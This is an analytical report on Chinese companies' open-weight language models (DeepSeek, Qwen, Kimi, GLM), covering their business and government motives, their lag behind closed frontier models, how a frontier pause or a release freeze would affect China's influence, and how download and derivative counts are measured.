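# China's open-weight AI models as a source of influence, and what a pause on releasing them would cost it

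## Open weights, the Chinese companies that publish them, and the question a pause raises

Several of China's leading AI companies publish the weights of their best language models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter them. The leading American developers mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Developers across Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, which Chinese diplomacy groups together as the Global South, now build on the Chinese models, and so do companies in the United States. Beijing presents the releases as a gift to poorer countries and cites them when it proposes rules and institutions for AI. Researchers and campaigners have called for an international pause on the most advanced AI. Depending on its terms, a pause could end the releases and whatever influence they bring China.

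### What a user gets

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Engineers measure the computation this takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), and laws that single out powerful models usually set their thresholds in that unit. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

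With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the file of weights stays with the developer or a licensed host. Customers' software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and customers pay for each use. The provider also controls how far customers can adapt the model, as *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) points out. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the file. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), defines such models by the freedom to download, use and modify them. A model made by adapting published weights, for example to a local language, is a derivative. Sunflower, a Ugandan model for several languages, is a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

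"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reserves "open source" for systems whose makers also supply the code and the data, under legal terms that the organisation approves. Few developers do this. Chinese officials and state media often say "open source" when they mean open weights.

| | What the user can do | What the user pays | Can the developer withdraw it? |
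|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Send requests; customise within the provider's limits | A charge per use, or a subscription | Yes |
| Open-weight model | Download, run and modify, within the licence | Usually nothing for the weights; hardware or a host's fee | Not the copies people already hold |
| Open-source model | The same, and also study or repeat the training | The same, plus the cost of any retraining | Not the copies people already hold |

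Some Chinese open-weight models have come with restrictive licences. *Beyond DeepSeek* records that Alibaba restricted two sizes of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research, and that DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, released in December 2024. Both companies loosened their terms in 2025, releasing Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 under standard software licences (Apache 2.0 and MIT, respectively) that permit almost any use, including resale.

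Running an open-weight model costs money even though the weights are free. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, still far too much for a single consumer machine, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), a report for the Chinese site IT Home. The model's "mixture of experts" design reduces computation by sending each piece of text through only a small part of the network, about 104 billion weights at a time according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That is under 4 percent of the total, but the operator still has to store all the weights.

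Most users of a model this large will therefore rent it. At launch, Moonshot's own API charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so the best open model does not undercut every closed one. Smaller models matter more to a university or startup with one good computer. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best systems of a year or less before (*Open-weight models*).

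Publishing a model's weights limits the developer's power to withdraw it. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had outrun its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A week later it published the weights, and anyone with enough hardware could run K3 without a subscription. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments handle open-weight models, stresses that nobody can recall released weights and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by further training. Safety researchers worry about that permanence, but a foreign buyer who fears a cut-off may value it. The developer can still withhold the weights of its next version.

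### The companies and their releases

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish capable models. Five companies matter most for what follows:

- DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, makes the V series of general models and R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, a family of models in many sizes.
- Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, makes Kimi, whose strengths are coding and the use of software tools.
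- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM, a line of general models that also handle coding and reasoning.
- MiniMax, another startup, makes the M series. Its M2.5 came out on February 12, 2026, three days before Qwen 3.5, by the chronology in Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*.

China's open-weight development began with Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and the next month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese labs rushed to respond, and many built their early models on Llama, though that dependence did not last. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1, which alarmed investors so much that the American chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Competition then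 pushed other Chinese companies to publish their weights. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Over the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, narrowly passed the American share, 17.1 percent to 15.8.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, it was the largest open-weight model yet. It ranked third on the tests of the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. Moonshot's *Kimi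 K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model on particular kinds of task.

### The distance to the best closed models

The effect of a pause depends partly on how far the Chinese models trail the American leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3, gives the most recent general estimate. It measures an open model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an Artificial Analysis index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

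The 93-day lag includes 29 days after Moonshot released the weights. On release day the lag was 64 days, shorter than at the launch of Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), Kimi K3 (95) or DeepSeek R1 (130). Such a lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

Other rankings differ on how close the same model comes to the leading models. Willison noted that at launch, Artificial Analysis's current index put K3.1 Pro behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On Agent Arena, it ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 of its sessions with real users.

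The gap is wider on cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated on October 16, 2026, that open-weight models were 6-7 months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

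The two figures concern different models, since Epoch AI published its estimate before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, but the difference in subject probably matters more. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index, so its own measures show a longer lag in security than overall. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint test by American and British government institutes that fits this pattern. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

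Some of the shortfall is deliberate. Moonshot removed security-related data from K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to publish the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's own comparison, in which a version trained with the data solved 90.5 percent of a set of hacking tasks within three attempts and the published version solved 81.0 percent. This modest reduction cannot explain why GLM-5.3, another company's model, lags.

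The cyber gap may also be shrinking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. General figures may understate the lag, however. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from some time after R1, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not. All these estimates also leave out the stronger models that companies keep to themselves. Three months is therefore best read as the low end for general ability.

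### Two kinds of halt

A frontier pause is an international agreement to stop or cap the training of the most capable AI models. A release freeze is a rule against publishing new weights. Governments could adopt either one alone or both together.

Suppose governments agreed only that nobody may train a model above a certain number of FLOP. Moonshot could still publish any model it had already trained, and Alibaba could keep releasing models below the cap. The gap between Chinese and American models might even close, because Chinese companies could keep working up to the cap while the leading American companies could not go past it. Much would depend on how the drafters counted post-training, the stage that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, toward the cap.

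A release freeze, by contrast, would let training continue everywhere and let companies sell access to their models, but not publish the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in roughly that position for twelve days. Customers could use it through Moonshot's service from October 23, but outsiders had only the company's promise to publish the weights by November 4. A freeze would make that situation permanent. China could impose one on its own companies through its export rules, without a treaty. Neither a training pause nor a release freeze would affect the copies of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi already on other people's machines.

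### What there might be to lose

Soft power is the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for a country's ability to get what it wants by attraction instead of payment or force. Chinese state media make a soft-power case for the models. Reporting on K3, Xinhua promised that the models would help close an "intelligence gap" for less developed nations, and tied them to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body that 29 countries agreed in Shanghai in July 2026 to set up at China's initiative. Downloads alone do not show whether this case persuades anyone. Munga argues that African developers who pick a Chinese model are choosing a product that suits them, and that this should not be read as choosing China.

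Influence can also run through technical standards. A formal standard is a specification adopted by a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. A de facto standard prevails because many people use it, without a formal decision to adopt it. Willison's trial of Kimi K3.1 Pro offers a small example. Willison reached Moonshot's servers with a command written for OpenAI's request format, which Moonshot's service accepts, so a leading Chinese model follows an American convention. Popular weights can also favour Chinese technology. Huawei announced that its AI chips would run K3.1 Pro, which gives anyone who wants the model a reason to consider the chips.

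The early history suggests that open release is more than a way for companies in second place to compete with the leaders. If it were only that, a pause that held every leader still would take away much of its purpose, and Beijing would lose little by giving it up. Meinhardt and colleagues write that users took to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough, even though other models did better at many tasks. A model can have all of these attractions without the frontier advancing. A pause would end the supply of new models that have them, though the old ones would stay in use. Does open release give China something it would miss even if every country's frontier stood still?

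## Why Chinese companies give their weights away

How much China would lose from a pause on open releases depends on who wants them and why. The companies decide whether to publish a model, and they could stop at any time for business reasons. The government could forbid publication but has mostly encouraged it. Companies and the government have different goals, and a pause would set back some of those goals more than others.

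### Fame, trust and a shortage of chips

Z.ai kept its best model closed in 2024. In a November 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, its director of product, Zixuan Li, explained why it changed course. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*, Z.ai learned from DeepSeek's R1 that a company could become famous for a free model and still earn money from a paid API. Li said you have to "expand the cake" before you take a bite. Much of the benefit comes in China, where technology media follow what prominent American engineers and executives say about models, and business customers consider a supplier's standing abroad. Praise on American social media therefore helps Z.ai sell there.

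Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the attention DeepSeek received showed other startups how open release could help them find investors and staff. DeepSeek itself had other reasons at the start. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* reports that the company had already committed to publishing all its models when it was funded by a hedge fund and had no plans to raise money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has argued that keeping a model closed would not stop competitors from catching up (Fortune, 2025), and if so, a company gives up little by publishing.

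Publishing weights also helps Chinese companies reach foreign customers who distrust their APIs. Li said that American companies "just don't accept your API" because they want their data to stay in the United States. They may still use Z.ai's GLM if they can run it on their own chips or rent it from an American host. Nathan Lambert, one of the interviewers, works at the American research institute Ai2 and reported being unable to sign up for a Chinese company's API at work, but using several Chinese models to train new ones. The distrust has limits, though. Z.ai also sells its own service abroad from servers in Singapore, and Li said that the United States supplied half of its overseas revenue, although India had more users.

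Chips are the other constraint. Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Companies have to divide their chips between serving users and training new models. Z.ai has been so short of chips that it has considered designing its own, according to *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* (Liu and Osawa). Once a company publishes its weights, anyone with spare chips can serve the model. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most at Moonshot's price. Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers, so it could hardly have served those customers itself.

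### Earning money from free weights

How a company hopes to profit depends on what else it sells. Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider, and a customer who builds on Qwen may later rent Alibaba's servers. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that Singapore's choice of Qwen for its national language model could bring cloud business to Alibaba from across Southeast Asia. Z.ai has no cloud to sell, so it has to make the model itself the selling point, as Li told the newsletter AI Proem. That puts Z.ai in competition with every other company that hosts GLM. Li said in the ChinaTalk interview that customers often ask what they would be paying for, and Z.ai offers them faster service, extras such as web search, and a coding subscription that spares users from counting tokens.

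Companies also delay the free version or leave features out of it. Z.ai gave subscribers GLM-5.2 three days before publishing the weights in June 2026, and Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only on its own service for twelve days. Alibaba's paid Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and handles a million tokens at once by default, which Qwen's model card lists among the paid model's advantages over the free weights.

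The newest method is to charge other hosts. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, only required very large users to display the model's name. For K3, Moonshot required big hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, and Alibaba then did something similar.

| Model | Licence | What large commercial users must do |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models since R1 | MIT | Nothing beyond the standard terms |
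| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | MIT | Nothing beyond the standard terms |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model | Apache 2.0 | Nothing beyond the standard terms |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Display the model's name, above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Sign an agreement with Moonshot, if they host models for others and their group's revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
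| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Obtain a separate licence, if they host models or sell an AI work assistant and revenue exceeds $50 million in 12 months |

The $50 million threshold comes from eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Webster writes that both companies want a share of the hosts' revenue. The chip shortage could then matter less to Moonshot, because a foreign host with plenty of Nvidia chips would run the model and Moonshot would receive part of the revenue. The trade publication Forkast describes the new terms as a break with the older practice of using open weights to advertise cloud services. Ordinary users still pay nothing for the weights, so the claim that China gives its models away remains true for most people who hear it, though less so for the companies that host the largest models.

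### What the government gets

Cheung and Wang say Beijing supports open weights because China is short of computing power. In 2025 China's technology giants put less than $40 billion into AI between them, against $350 billion or more from America's four biggest. China cannot match that spending on hardware, so it publishes models and lets developers around the world improve them for free.

Some evidence suggests that the improvements are real. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official releases from American and Chinese model families with 1,792 models that other developers had adapted from them. In each size class, the best of the adapted models repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on standard tests. But the best of 1,792 models will look good partly because there were so many attempts, and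 some developers will have tuned their models to the tests. The advantage also shrank as models grew, so a very large model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro probably gains least. And when developers publish their improvements, American companies can use them too.

A second benefit is that when a leading model's weights are public, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can adjust their hardware and software to run it well. Nvidia's strength rests partly on CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Liang told investors that domestic products were quickly eroding CUDA's advantage, though China could not yet make enough of them and it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. According to the leaked minutes in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and Liang said that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support the domestic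 industry, a goal the state shares.

Beijing also wants independence from foreign suppliers. A ministry, a bank or an army unit that holds the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no provider can cut it off. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whom Cheung and Wang cite, point out that a closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its provider could still cut users off. Chinese officials have acted on this. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 count of at least 72 local government agencies that had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

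Only the unpaid improvements and the models' use in diplomacy depend on publishing the weights to the whole world. Moonshot could give its weights to Huawei under a private contract, and a ministry could license a copy for its own machines. If a release freeze still allowed private transfers, Beijing could keep much of what it wants for its chipmakers and its security, even as it gave up the foreign audience.

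### Whether American restrictions pushed China toward openness

If export controls made open models attractive to China, a pause that came with looser controls might weaken the attraction. Jin and colleagues offer the most direct test, using four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 9, 2022, which subsidised chipmaking in the United States, and the export rules of October 7, 2022, October 17, 2023 and December 2, 2024. Around each date, they counted how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, made their own copy of a project, known as a fork. They compared projects related to language models with other projects, and each week's count with the count for the week before the event.

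Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series associated with China and by 0.012 in the American series. Across a thousand projects, that is 143 extra copies a week compared with 12. The difference was greatest around the export controls that directly restricted access to chips.

These numbers cannot establish that the controls caused the rise, and Jin and colleagues report only an association. The weakest point is how they separate the two countries. They had no locations for the GitHub activity, so they used the time of day, assigning activity up to hour 17 to China and later activity to the United States. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as in GitHub's public logs, the "Chinese" hours also include the working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. They also cover 18 hours out of 24, so an equal rise around the clock would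 look three times as large for China. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of what Chinese developers did, although the longer window would not by itself make the gap twelvefold.

Other news may also have contributed. DeepSeek published V3 on December 26, 2024, just over three weeks after the last of the four events, and developers would have forked related projects whatever Washington had done. A fork also shows only that someone wanted to use an open tool, which does little to explain why Alibaba or Moonshot supplied one.

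Jin and colleagues look for the government's motives in Chinese policy documents and find openness tied to three aims: a larger community of developers, common standards and rules, and technological self-reliance. They do not explain how they chose or coded the documents, so nobody can check how often each aim appears or whether other readers would agree. The link to self-reliance is partly their own inference. The Five-Year Plans they cite make self-reliance a national priority, and the researchers add that open models can serve it.

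The dates in those documents matter more than the coding. The State Council promoted open, collaborative innovation in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy and championed open source in its 2017 AI plan, years before the first of the four events. Export controls probably gave Beijing a stronger reason to favour openness, but they did not create that preference, so lifting them would not necessarily end it.

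### How far the state is in charge

The behaviour of Chinese companies does not fit well with the idea that they are carrying out a government plan to release weights. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has kept its Doubao models closed even while official documents praised open source. Li said that ByteDance dominates the sale of API access in China.

Alibaba has changed its policy more than once. It published most of the Qwen family but kept its strongest line, Max, closed from its start in January 2025, and offered Qwen 3 Max only through its paid service. In January 2026 the Chinese news outlet The Paper described a dispute inside the company. According to Cheung and Wang's summary, the technical team wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. The managers'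 view prevailed for a while. Alibaba sold the top version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which Webster attributes to its being a cloud provider, with the servers to meet demand and other services to sell. It also kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May.

Then, in July, Alibaba announced that it would publish Qwen 3.8 Max, which the Qwen team calls its first open release of a Max-class model. Willison reports a theory from the technology analyst Ben Thompson that President Xi Jinping influenced the decision by calling for open source in a speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference on July 17. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* gives a commercial explanation: rivals had shown that cheap open models could win market share, and Alibaba wanted influence over the agents that people would build on them. Moonshot, a smaller rival, took the lead in open models when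 it released Kimi K3 in the same week as the speech. That gave Alibaba a good reason to respond even if Xi had no influence, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

Beijing can overrule companies. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to abandon its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had already moved it to Singapore (Sun 2026, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*). Yet there is no sign that Beijing objected when Alibaba kept its best models closed for a year and a half. That suggests it did not think every leading model had to be released, at least while other Chinese companies were releasing theirs.

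Sun argues that the state influences companies through subsidies rather than orders. Several cities issue vouchers that refund part of a company's computing costs, and some refund more if the company uses Chinese chips. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone refunds 40 percent for domestic chips and 30 percent for others, and Hangzhou refunds 30 and 20 percent. The higher rates give companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but the vouchers Sun describes do not depend on open release, so they give companies no particular reason to publish weights. Meinhardt and colleagues find that some local governments offer support aimed at open-source work, but they describe most state help as indirect, through trained engineers, research funding and computing infrastructure.

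DeepSeek is the clearest case of a company that chose openness first and attracted the state's interest afterwards. It had little or no direct state support before its V3 model brought it wide attention, and Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after that. The relationship has since grown closer. In 2026 the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of the state's main vehicles for backing the industry, joined DeepSeek's first outside fundraising (Fortune, 2026). Liang pledged to investors that DeepSeek would keep developing open models, a policy the fund presumably welcomed but had not brought about.

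### Whether the business can last without subsidy

Running a finished model can pay well. DeepSeek calculated in February 2025 that R1's API could bring in $562,027 on an average day, with a profit of 545 percent over running costs, according to ChinaTalk. The calculation leaves out research and training, which cost far more, and margins have probably fallen since. According to a transcript translated by Momentum Works, a Singapore-based consultancy, Liang told investors in May 2026 that the business was no longer especially profitable and that China had too many companies building basic models. He expected three or four to remain in real competition. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript.

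DeepSeek's sales are substantial and can keep its existing models running, but they cannot pay for a race with the American leaders. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of at least $400 million by June 2026, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026). Investors, including the state fund, are covering the difference. The $7.4 billion they provided is up to eighteen times that annual rate. Liang, whose personal wealth had funded the company until then, supplied 40 percent of the new money.

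City vouchers cover very little of the companies' costs. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, budgets 250 million yuan (about $37 million) a year for its whole programme, which is less than a tenth of DeepSeek's annual revenue. Yizhuang caps its refund at 20 million yuan (about $3 million) per company. That money can matter to a young startup, but DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep publishing their models without it. Losing investors' confidence would hurt the startups more, while Alibaba can fund Qwen from its other businesses for as long as it thinks the model helps them.

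Liang told the investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put everything into selling API access, and that this could support a publicly listed company. A halt to training would remove DeepSeek's largest expense and leave it with a product to sell. A release freeze would not stop those sales either, but it would end the open releases that made DeepSeek known and led cautious foreign customers to use its models at all.

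## How widely Chinese open models are used, and how use is measured

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer see who uses them, because anyone can copy the file and run it on their own machines. Researchers therefore count what they can observe: downloads, derivative models, text passing through one marketplace, models named in scientific papers, and chatbot use. Chinese models have gained quickly on most of these measures since 2024 and now lead other open models on several. Their share of all AI use is much harder to estimate, and the number of people who use them in developing countries is harder still.

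### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed count of language models. It tracks about 1,500 on Hugging Face and assigns each to China, the United States or Europe by where its developer is headquartered. The report grew out of Lambert's campaign for stronger American open models, and a Chinese lead supports his case, but the list of models is public, so others can check it.

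Cumulative downloads of these models rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Downloads of Chinese models grew from 97 million to 1.15 billion, passing those of American models in late July 2025. American models grew from 177 million to 723 million. The Chinese lead depends on Alibaba's Qwen, which had 942 million downloads, or 82 percent of the Chinese total. The other Chinese models together had fewer than half as many downloads as Meta's Llama.

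Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, whether a person or a program makes it. Software companies often run automatic tests whenever a programmer changes something, and a test that fetches a small language model 50 times a day adds more than 18,000 downloads in a year, though nobody reads the output. Downloads can also understate use, because a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

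Automated requests inflate the figures for small models most. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The most downloaded model in their lists for May 2026 is Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that handles images as well as text, with 207 million downloads. The ten most popular models above 250 billion weights, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, have 119 million combined.

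On the same lists, Chinese models do not lead in every size class. Lambert and Brand sort models into seven classes. American models ranked first in four of them, and Chinese models ranked first in the two smallest and the largest. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, more than six times as many as the second-ranked model in its size class.

To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand propose a "relative adoption metric". They divide a model's downloads a given number of days after release by the tenth-highest figure for models in its size class at the same age. A score of 1 means the model matches the tenth most downloaded in its class. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b scored about 20. Models from famous Chinese labs are not always widely downloaded. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked them, although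 Z.ai's next model, GLM-5, reached 20 after a month.

The sixfold growth in a year is probably overstated, because it compares a filtered figure with a partly unfiltered one. Up to July 10, 2025, Lambert and Brand used a statistical filter to remove sudden unexplained spikes in downloads, but from August they added the raw counts. They also give a total of more than 3 billion downloads for the same models over the whole period, without reconciling it with the 2.04 billion figure; the filter may explain the difference. The method changed within weeks of China's total passing America's, but this is unlikely to have produced the Chinese lead by itself, since other measures that do not depend on the filter moved the same way.

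China's share of downloads also varies widely depending on which models are counted. It is 56 percent in Lambert and Brand's cumulative total, while Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41 percent over the past year. A table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 44.2 percent for 2025, counting only downloads in a model's first year, which helps developers who release new models often. China overtook the United States in the year to August 2025 with only 17.1 percent. The shares differ partly because Lambert and Brand leave out models from individuals or scattered groups without a clear home country, to which Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads on its platform.

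### Ten billion downloads or two billion

In July 2026 Xinhua reported that worldwide downloads of Chinese open-weight language models had passed 10 billion. It credited the figure to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and gave no method. A few months earlier, Lambert and Brand had counted 2.04 billion downloads for all countries, including 1.15 billion for Chinese models. Xinhua's figure is almost nine times their count for Chinese models.

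Some of the gap arises because Chinese developers use domestic platforms such as ModelScope and AtomGit as well as Hugging Face, which is run by an American company. AtomGit had more than 11 million registered users. Comparing Alibaba's and Hugging Face's download counts for Qwen gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In August 2026 Alibaba said that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Hugging Face had just reported 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of the year, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026).

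Within days, news reports described Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads in three ways. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that the downloads had come in the past six months. eWeek called them cumulative across all platforms, as did *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a notice from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Zhang (2026), in the state-run *Global Times* article *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, attributed the 3 billion to Hugging Face, whose own figure was a third lower.

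| Who counted | What the count covers | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Chinese language models on their list; Hugging Face only; to March 2026 | 1.15 billion |
| Table in The Decoder | Chinese models of all kinds; Hugging Face only; 2025, in each model's first year | 2.7 billion |
| Hugging Face, as reported by eWeek | Qwen; Hugging Face only; January to July 2026 | 2.045 billion |
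| Alibaba, as reported by Rai and eWeek | Qwen; all platforms; either six months or since the start | More than 3 billion |
| *People's Daily*, as reported by Xinhua | Chinese language models; platforms and period not given | More than 10 billion |

The second big difference is which models each count includes. The Decoder's table covers the whole platform, including image models and the small tools that programs use to search text. Lambert and Brand exclude both. The Decoder's count for 2025 alone is more than twice Lambert and Brand's total for Chinese models since late 2023.

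Adding that 2.7 billion to Hugging Face's 2.045 billion for Qwen in 2026 gives about 4.7 billion, nearly half of what the *People's Daily* claimed. If Alibaba's 3 billion covers roughly the same months as Hugging Face's figure, other platforms added about another billion for Qwen. That leaves more than 4 billion unaccounted for. Some of it would be downloads of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in 2026, downloads before 2025, and downloads from Chinese platforms of models by companies other than Alibaba. Xinhua does not say how much came from each.

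The comparison is favourable to the *People's Daily* claim, which covers only language models, because the 2.7 billion includes other kinds of models too. Repeated automatic requests inflate every figure in the table, though Lambert and Brand filtered out some of them until mid-2025. The 10 billion could be an accurate total of everything that every platform recorded, but outsiders cannot check it. It cannot be the number of users, because it exceeds the world's population.

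### Derivatives

Adapting a model takes more effort than downloading it, so derivatives are better evidence that somebody chose a model to build on. Developers who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can add a tag naming its parent model. Lambert and Brand count these tags, leaving out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer.

By this count, Chinese models were the base for 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026. The European share, which had reached 58 percent in January 2024 because of the French company Mistral, fell to 4 percent. Qwen alone accounted for 69 percent in February 2026, leaving about 1 percent for all other Chinese families. February was probably unusual, because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40 percent or more, with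 Meta and Google at about 10 percent each.

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with Qwen gaining 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of the year. The steady pace suggests that developers keep returning to Qwen between launches. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reports that Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, about what that pace would produce. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Derivatives on other platforms may make up the difference, but Alibaba does not explain in its published statement how it counted.

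A large number of derivatives can still mean little use, because a student's weekend experiment counts as much as a model that a hospital uses every day. The third-largest source in Hugging Face's summer count was Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed versions of other people's models and versions ready for further training. Many of these extend the Qwen family, so Hugging Face's total probably includes repackaged copies of the kind that Lambert and Brand exclude. Spam also produced a false peak in June 2024 that Lambert and Brand's filter did not remove.

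### Text processed on OpenRouter

Token counts measure use more directly, because they rise only when someone runs a model. The marketplace OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly token figures for its ten most-used open models. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026.

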